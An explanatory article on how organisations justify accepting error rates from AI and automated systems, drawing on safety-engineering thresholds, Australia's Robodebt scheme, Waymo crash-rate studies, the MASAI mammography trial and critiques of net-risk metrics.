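# Arguments for accepting errors from AI systems, and whether markets, regulators, auditors and insurers keep those errors in check

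## What it means to accept an error rate

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer cars, read medical scans, screen job applicants, check claims for public benefits and answer questions on almost any subject. Engineers can often reduce the number of mistakes these systems make, but rarely to zero, so whoever puts such a system into use decides, openly or by default, that some amount of error is acceptable. People in different fields defend that decision with the same few arguments. Most of the terms needed to weigh those arguments come from safety engineering, where engineers have long had to decide when an aircraft, a railway or a chemical plant is safe enough.

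### Why a rate alone does not state a harm

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error: crashes per million miles, say, or wrong answers per hundred questions. Exposure is how many such opportunities there are. Severity is how much harm an error does when it happens. If every error did the same harm, the total would be a simple product:

harm = error rate × exposure × severity

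An error rate alone does not measure harm, because errors differ in severity. Analysts therefore either use an average severity or add up the harm from each class of error.

Suppose an office's staff decide 20,000 cases a year and get 2% of them wrong, which is 400 errors. The office then buys a system that errs in only 1% of cases and, because each decision now costs almost nothing, runs 1,000,000 cases through it. The system makes 10,000 errors, 25 times as many as the staff made, even though its error rate is half theirs.

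Whether the public is worse off depends on what used to happen to the other 980,000 cases. If staff elsewhere decided them, also with a 2% error rate, then staff made 20,000 errors in all and the system has halved that number. If nobody used to decide those cases, the system makes 200 errors where staff made 400, but it also makes 9,800 new ones. Anyone who judges the system by comparing error rates is assuming that staff used to decide all the cases.

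The second situation resembles Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and demanded money back where the two did not seem to match. The scheme used data-matching and averaging rather than machine learning, but the arithmetic is the same. Before automation, officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, according to the Royal Commission report, as quoted by the association Self-Employed Australia. The automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a Senate report, states that at least 200,000 people were affected between November 2016 and March 2017. Bushell-Embling (2017), in *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system*, gave the reported error rate as 20%, or around 4,000 wrong notices a week, which means the system sent as many wrong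 notices in five weeks as officials had reviewed files in a year.

Deciding whether to accept an error rate also requires considering how severe the errors are. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause its adverse effects, together with a measure of the effect. A chatbot that gets one film date in a hundred wrong has the same error rate as a scanner that misses one tumour in a hundred, but the scanner poses a much greater risk.

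### False positives and false negatives

A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, a system reports something that is not there, such as a debt that a welfare recipient does not owe. In a false negative, it misses something, such as an overpayment. The two usually harm different people. The wrong notices in Australia were false positives that harmed the recipients, whereas taxpayers bear the loss when nobody notices an overpayment.

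Suppose 10,000 out of 1,000,000 files contain an overpayment. A system that never flags anyone gets only those 10,000 files wrong, so its error rate is 1%. Another system flags all 10,000 overpayments and also 10,000 people who owe nothing. Its error rate is also 1%, but half of its flags are wrong. Many automated systems give each case a score, and the operator picks the score above which the system acts. Moving that cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the operator is also deciding who is harmed by the system's mistakes.

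An error rate also depends on the denominator. The reported Australian figure of 20% was a share of notices sent. An agency could truthfully report a much smaller figure by dividing the same number of wrong notices by all the records it had compared, including those on which it took no action.

### How safety engineers decide that a risk is acceptable

Safety engineers distinguish an activity's inherent risk, which exists before any precautions are taken, from its residual risk, which remains after all planned safety measures are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries use this distinction to check a system against criteria they set beforehand. Accepting an error rate means accepting a residual risk, and industries with a long history of accidents have developed several rules for doing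 so.

The simplest way to accept an error rate is to set a fixed threshold. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. European rail rules cap the rate of purely technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences, according to Global Railway Review.

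The value of a threshold depends on the authority of whoever sets it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to each manufacturer. Many organisations instead draw up a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability with cells coloured green, yellow or red. Van Veen (2014) argues in *Is it safe enough?* that this method is weak because the people using the matrix choose the values in its margins themselves. Measuring a risk is work for experts, but according to The Open University, deciding what is tolerable is the responsibility of society as a whole, in which no group has a privileged position by right.

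British law instead requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave the risk alone only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. HSE distinguishes this from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a safety measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A guard that costs £1.5 million and prevents harm worth £1 million therefore fails the ordinary test but may still be compulsory under ALARP.

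No formula sets how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate, though a larger initial risk justifies a higher threshold. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it spares five workers bruised knees, and obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most decisions don't involve this calculation, because inspectors compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice.

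HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major industrial hazards, treats some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE concedes the "uncomfortable thought" that people will sometimes come to harm even where an employer has met this standard, since only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

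The French rail rule is a comparison. Engineers call it GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", and French law calls it GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A new metro or tram line must be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as what already exists. Put so briefly, the rule sounds permissive. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for guided transport, shows how tightly the authorities have drawn it:

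- The standard moves with the state of the art, so matching an old line's safety record may not be enough.
- A planner may not claim credit for travellers who give up more dangerous road journeys, because that would inevitably drag down the safety of future rail systems.
- Fewer individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot make up for weaker protection against collective ones, such as derailments.
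- Where a planner argues from an existing system, that system needs a good operating record and the state's inspectors must accept it as the reference.

The guide also says that numbers alone cannot show that a whole transport system meets the rule, because too many factors interact. AI developers and carmakers use related but looser standards, including positive risk balance (an automated system may run if it causes less total harm than the people it replaces) and marginal risk (the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline).

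### An example: the tender-evaluation safety case

An organisation can set out its reasons for accepting a risk in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a short safety case about government tenders. Traditionally, two officials score each bid independently and then reconcile their differences. A pilot system replaced one official with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which received the bid and the scoring criteria and produced an assessment with reasons.

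There is no official correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how often the two reviewers disagreed, using 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of their judgements, and pairs of one human and the model in 2.8%. The researchers apply two rules in the safety case. The new process must be no worse than the old one, and its inconsistency rate must stay within a fixed limit of 5%. It meets both, and they conclude that the AI-based process "can be safely adopted".

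The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The test measures agreement rather than correctness, so if the model and the official both fall for the same well-written but weak bid, the result counts as a success. The gap of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than half a tender out of 200, which supports "about the same" but hardly "better". A system that disagreed with its human colleague in 4.9% of cases would also have passed the 5% limit, although that is clearly more often than two humans disagree with each other. The limit also takes no account of how serious the errors are, in public money misspent or suppliers wrongly turned away, or of how many tenders the system would handle, although the attraction of such a system is that it can handle more work.

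Lee and colleagues do recommend continued monitoring, and they identify similar gaps elsewhere. In the 112 studies they reviewed, claims of "no worse than" often came without any account of whether anyone had ever checked the baseline, and at most 10% of the studies tied their claims to monitoring in use.

### The arguments for accepting errors

The tender case rests on one common defence of imperfect AI, the comparison with people. Others appear in National Law Review's *How Perfect Will AI Need to Be?* (2021), an opinion article about self-driving cars, hiring tools and regulation. Its author wanted lawmakers to compare AI with "the current system, not the ideal system", and added that American law already exists to "catch and correct" some wrong decisions. The two remarks belong to different families of argument. One family holds that the errors are tolerable:

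- People make more errors than the AI system does.
- No system can be perfect, so the existence of errors is no reason to reject one.
- The benefits of the system outweigh the harm from its errors.

The other family holds that someone will catch the errors:

- Competition will punish bad systems, because customers will go elsewhere.
- Regulators are watching and will step in.
- Auditors will check the systems and find their faults.
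- Insurers will price the risk, so that careless operators pay more.
- Several checks, each imperfect, add up to a reliable one.

Evidence about rates, exposure and severity can settle much of the dispute over whether errors are tolerable, but not whether anyone will catch them, which depends on what institutions can see, what standards they apply and what powers they have. When pressed, defenders of a system often switch between arguing that its errors are tolerable and arguing that they will be caught. Someone who admits that an error rate is too high may still favour deployment, trusting that a regulator or the market will deal with the worst cases.

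### A test of oversight: detect, judge, correct

Oversight here means that someone other than the operator can detect errors, judge them and force a correction. A check counts as oversight only if it includes all three abilities.

Detection requires that an outsider can find out that an error has happened. This is hard when the people affected do not know that a machine decided their case or, as with the tenders, when there is no agreed right answer. Judgement requires enough information to assess the error and a standard that the operator did not write. Correction requires the power to make the operator fix the system, compensate people, or halt or withdraw the product.

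Robodebt shows how large the gap between these abilities can be. People detected the errors early. According to the Parliament of Australia, recipients and whistleblowers told journalists that the system was sending out erroneous letters, and the journalists then wrote articles claiming that the department had removed human oversight before it raised the debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The Ombudsman gave a judgement in April, when *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) reported deficiencies that had "affected the quality of decisions" and that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced.

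The scheme nevertheless continued until 2020, ending only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Royal Commission also examined the checks and balances that might have stopped the scheme earlier but "did not or could not", including the lawyers involved, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and the Ombudsman.

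## The argument that AI makes fewer errors than people

The most common defence of an imperfect system is that the people who would otherwise do the work are worse at it. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the road safety offices of American states, made this case for driverless cars in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (July 2026). Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained of a double standard, saying the public expects these vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He wanted "progress, not perfection", the standard that earlier inventions such as seat belts and airbags had to meet, and he wanted people to judge the cars on millions of miles of data rather than on "a single viral video".

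The complaint is partly justified. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. Few people propose banning human driving because of these deaths. By contrast, one crash each was enough to end the driverless programmes of Uber and the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023.

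The strongest version of the argument is that if society rejects self-driving cars, passengers will still need to get home, so a person will drive them, and people crash more often. Anyone who rejects self-driving cars because they sometimes crash is therefore choosing more crashes, even if they are of a more familiar kind.

This argument requires an error rate for the system and one for people doing the same task (the human baseline), both measured in the same way. For most uses of AI, nobody has the human baseline. Driving is an exception, because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive.

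### How to compute a human baseline

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, built human baselines from police reports and mileage data. They work for Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service. Once an analyst has the human rate, the comparison takes two lines:

expected crashes = human crash rate × miles the system drove

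reduction = 1 − (observed crashes ÷ expected crashes)

Error rates for AI and people are hard to compare, partly because they can be measured in different units. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

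The comparison also depends on which people are included. Most studies use all drivers in the area, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving. Sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study

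The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They left out motorways, where Waymo was not yet running driverless cars.

Their main problem was that companies and people report different things. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. A person usually has to tell the police only about an injury or about damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and many people do not report even that. So the researchers filtered the companies' reports:

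1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22%.
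4. Of those 159, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of these the car had no human driver.

An incident always counted as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if a passenger complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three authors had to agree on how to classify each incident, and all three discussed any incident without that agreement.

Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million miles without a driver in this period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance, so Waymo had 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% fewer.

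| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

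The Austin figure means very little because it rests on two crashes. San Francisco is more interesting because the reduction there is only half as large as in Phoenix. The mix of cities exaggerated the overall reduction only slightly. Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, whereas human mileage was split more evenly between Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage gives about 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and the reduction becomes 67%.

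The result depends much more on the third step, in which three researchers read short descriptions that the companies wrote themselves and judged which incidents a reasonable person would report. Before that step, Waymo had 372 driverless incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. Comparing those two rates would be unfair, because Waymo's includes even minor scrapes and the human rate includes only police-reported crashes.

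The IIHS researchers judged 17% of Waymo's driverless incidents to be reportable, and the true share would have to be about 54% for the two rates to be equal. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, partly checked these judgments by having a language model apply a written version of the same test to the federal reports. The model classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, to about 79 crashes, the reduction would still be around 61%.

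Company-written descriptions also affect judgements about which car hit which. Recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Jang's model identified this in only seven of them from the descriptions alone. Jang therefore used the contact records to study rear-end crashes. Human-driven vehicles are as likely to strike as to be struck, whereas driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The IIHS similarly found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

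### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison, covering 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its staff choose the methods, but they publish the mileage and the identification number of each crash so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

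Waymo reports "55 fewer" serious-injury crashes. If 55 is 94.8% of the expected number, then about 58 crashes were expected (55 ÷ 0.948) and Waymo's cars had three. The same calculation for crashes with any injury gives about 1,024 expected and 183 observed.

Three is so far below 58 that chance cannot explain the gap. If the 58 is right, the reduction is between 85% and 99%, using a standard 95% interval for a count of three rare events. The count could still rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only once it has a police report confirming a serious injury or death, and it marks the others as unknown. Five more crashes would still leave a reduction of 86%. The headline figure has also been steady, at 92% over 170 million miles in Waymo's March 2026 update and 94% over 220 million in its June 2026 update, although the June total includes the miles in the March one.

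The first of two important corrections to the human baseline accounts for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes do not reach the police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. This raises the baseline for injury crashes from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the correction increases its reported reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. It does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues dealt with the same problem by removing minor incidents from the driverless data instead.

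The second correction is for location. Robotaxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where everyone crashes more. Suppose that people have 4 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 1 in its suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that drives four fifths of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 3.4. If the fleet has 1.7 crashes per million miles, its rate is slightly above the city's human average but half what people would have with the same mix of driving. Chen and colleagues set out this method in *Dynamic benchmarks*, and Waymo uses it to weight the human rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there.

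Location probably explains much of the difference between the two sources on San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of that gap. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Both sources still show reductions in injury crashes in the city, of 76% and 90%. Neither could adjust for time of day, though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

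Injury comparisons also favor robotaxis because a robotaxi between fares has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. In Jang's sample of 167 crashes of driverless cars from several companies, someone was hurt in 28%, against 66% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% among driverless cars with people aboard, so empty cars explain about 42% of that gap. But they cannot explain most of Waymo's overall advantage, because an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

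All these figures count crashes regardless of fault. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist's article for Understanding AI, covers Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the Waymo cars' apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One Waymo drove onto a motorway by mistake and stopped just past the entrance ramp, and two other vehicles collided as one tried to get round it.

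### Why there is no firm figure for deaths

The evidence that AI makes fewer errors is weakest for deaths, which is where the double-standard complaint starts. In the areas and on the types of road that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crash involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

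The national road death rate is not a substitute, because it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and includes motorways and country roads. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its driverless cars have been in at least two. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him. Neither account describes a Waymo running into anyone.

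Two fatal crashes against an expected six suggest a lower rate but do not establish one. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as human drivers, two or fewer would still occur about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it combines deaths with serious injuries. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) provides human baselines for the 50 largest American urban areas for use in future assessments.

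### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

The corrections in the driving studies are all meant to make two different groups comparable after the fact. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning people to the two groups by chance. The strongest medical example is the Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, whose final results were published in January 2026.

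Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

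The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Their number is a good measure of what the screening missed. In this respect the trial was much stronger than the test of AI on government tenders, where nobody knew the right answer.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside that limit, so the trial succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other.

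Other results did favour AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others might have appeared later and some might never have caused harm, but the trial cannot distinguish between the two. Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis,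 the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the patient.

MASAI tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that software could read mammograms alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they address different questions.

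A system's performance does not by itself predict how well people will do when they use it. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### How far these results reach

The driving evidence supports a strong claim about Waymo's cars on city streets in the years studied. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". In its statement, GHSA goes from Waymo's record to the standard for autonomous vehicles in general, which is a much larger inference.

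*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The two companies had argued at about the same time that their cars made fewer errors than people, but this was true only of Waymo's. Outsiders cannot test the claim for most of Waymo's current competitors, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data.

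The setting can affect crash rates as much as the company does. Waymo's published comparison excludes motorways, where the company has driven few miles so far, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. Crash rates also leave out faults that rarely end in a crash, such as driving past stopped school buses, which Smart Cities Dive mentions alongside the IIHS results.

The error rates of both people and AI systems also change over time. NHTSA estimates that American road deaths fell for 16 quarters in a row, so a system that only matched human drivers in 2022 would compare less well with those in 2026. Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, and a new version could be better or worse than the average of the old ones.

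In medicine, a product can change before its trial has finished. The Swedish MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. The newer version may well be better, but a hospital that installs it is using software that MASAI did not test.

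## What a lower average error rate leaves out

Even if driverless cars crash less often than people do, their crash rate is an average over every mile they drove and everyone they might have hit. In 2017 an ethics commission of the German transport ministry said governments should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that German carmakers have since made positive risk balance their guide to acceptable safety. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, accept the rule but call it "necessary but insufficient".

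Some objections are about whether the comparison with people really shows that AI systems make fewer errors. If one of these is right, the argument for accepting the errors fails. Other objections apply even if AI systems do make fewer errors. They concern who suffers from the remaining errors, or whether a competent person would have made them. These objections don't defeat the argument, but they add conditions to it.

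### Which driver, and in which car

Koopman and Widen imagine a new self-driving car with expensive safety equipment, driving in fair weather on empty city streets. Its makers compare it with the average driver, whose car is 12 years old and has fewer safety features. That driver also drives on dangerous country roads, at dusk and in snow, and is sometimes drunk. The new car would look safer even if its computer drove no better than a person.

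In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as frequent on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Koopman and Widen compare this with research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate self-driving cars that are four or five times as safe as human drivers, and would broadly accept them if they were a hundred times as safe. Self-driving cars could therefore appear four times as safe as human drivers only because their death rate on safer roads was compared with the human rate on more dangerous ones.

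Leaving out drunk drivers also changes the comparison. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles on average, but drunk drivers cover 5% of those miles and have 23 crashes per million, while everyone else has 3. A robotaxi with 3.5 crashes per million miles crashes 12.5% less often than the average and 17% more often than a sober driver. The average is the right benchmark for a city that is replacing a cross-section of its traffic, but a sober parent deciding whether to drive the children or send them by robotaxi should use the sober drivers' rate of 3.

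A defender can reply that analysts know about these problems and correct for them, as the driving studies did for place and type of road. This reply works when the measured advantage is as large as Waymo's. A company that announced a 10% advantage over "human drivers" would show very little, because any one of these choices could reverse the result.

### When better brakes hide a worse driver

The age of the car leads to a problem that Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. A manufacturer adds a safety feature that prevents many crashes, then adds a computer driver that causes some. As long as the computer causes fewer than the feature prevents, the car still compares well with the older cars around it. With invented numbers:

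| Driver and car | Crashes over the same distance |
|---|---|
| People in the average car on the road | 100 |
| People in the new car, with automatic emergency braking | 80 |
| The computer in the new car, with the same brakes | 90 |

The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than human drivers have, even though switching the computer on raises the new car's crashes from 80 to 90.

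Something similar may already have happened with driving automation that a person has to supervise. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, who estimated that early adopters of one such feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the American fleet as a whole, which mostly lacked similar equipment.

Even if there is a risk subsidy, meaning that better equipment hides a worse driver, someone who would otherwise have ridden in an old car is still safer in the new one. But it would then be wrong to claim that the computer makes fewer errors than a person, because a person with the same brakes would make fewer still. In Waymo's case the subsidy would have to be very large. IIHS researchers measured a 68% reduction, so better equipment alone would have to prevent more than two thirds of human crashes to hide a worse driver.

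### When the remaining harm falls on someone else

In another of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. This is an extreme case of risk transfer, where total harm falls but one identifiable group suffers more. In Goodall's milder case, automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The European Commission's 2020 ethics report on automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls.

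Supporters of the cars reply that rejecting them also leads to deaths, and that the number can be calculated. Halving the 36,640 American road deaths of 2025 would save 18,320 lives a year. Someone who rejects the cars to protect the children at the bus stop is also choosing those 18,320 deaths, and some of the victims will be children too. Their deaths are just as bad even though nobody can name them in advance. Kalra and Groves made a similar argument in a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, which held that even cars 10% safer than human drivers should go into use. On the 2025 figures, making every American car 10% safer would save about 3,660 lives a year.

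This reply is strong if the only options are to use the cars as they are or not at all, but there is usually a third option, which is to correct the fault first. When all the deaths happen at school buses, they follow a pattern that engineers can often correct. If the correction took a month, about 1,530 more people would die during the wait, but the corrected cars would then save 1,530 more people every month than the uncorrected ones, because in this example no other deaths remain. The operator might even avoid the wait by keeping the cars away from school buses until the fault is corrected, which would retain most of the benefit.

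The number of lives saved also depends on how much the cars drive, and national figures assume that everyone uses them. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's driverless mileage, and its cars were in at least two, so refusing them would so far have led to at most about four more fatal crashes. A government that demands a correction now gives up far fewer lives than it would if half the country already travelled this way.

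Goodall's pedestrians are a harder case if no correction exists. Someone who counts every life equally will accept the trade because it saves 900 lives. Someone else may object that pedestrians get nothing from the car that kills them, whereas its passengers chose to ride in it. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such a transfer of risk, especially if it falls on children, disabled people or road workers. They may well be right, but public rejection would not show that counting every life equally is wrong.

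They also apply the objection to harms and benefits that fall at different times. A company that tests immature self-driving cars on public roads puts current road users at extra risk to make future ones safer. When Uber's test car killed someone in 2018, the company's cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. The reply that the technology will save lives is weakest here, because the deaths come first and the benefit depends on the technology succeeding.

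The transfer of risk from one group to another limits the argument from lower total harm but doesn't refute it. Total harm can fall while harm to one group rises, so anyone who relies on a lower total has to show how the harm is divided among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others.

### Negligence in a single crash

Courts judge drivers on what they did in a particular crash, not on their average record. Koopman and Widen describe a computer-driven car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer's advertising invited him to do. A human driver who did this would probably be found negligent and might be charged with homicide. Neither forty years of perfect driving nor having saved a thousand lives would be a defence. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold computer drivers to the same standard, with the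 manufacturer responsible.

Someone can accept the negligence objection and still want the cars on the road, because whether to permit a system and who should pay for a particular error are separate decisions. A hospital with the best surgical record in the country must pay when one of its surgeons operates on the wrong leg, but that is no reason to send patients to a worse hospital. Under the negligence objection, a good overall record doesn't excuse a particular crash or justify leaving a dangerous behavior uncorrected. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that did not come to a full stop at stop signs, and nobody had to show that those cars were worse than human drivers overall.

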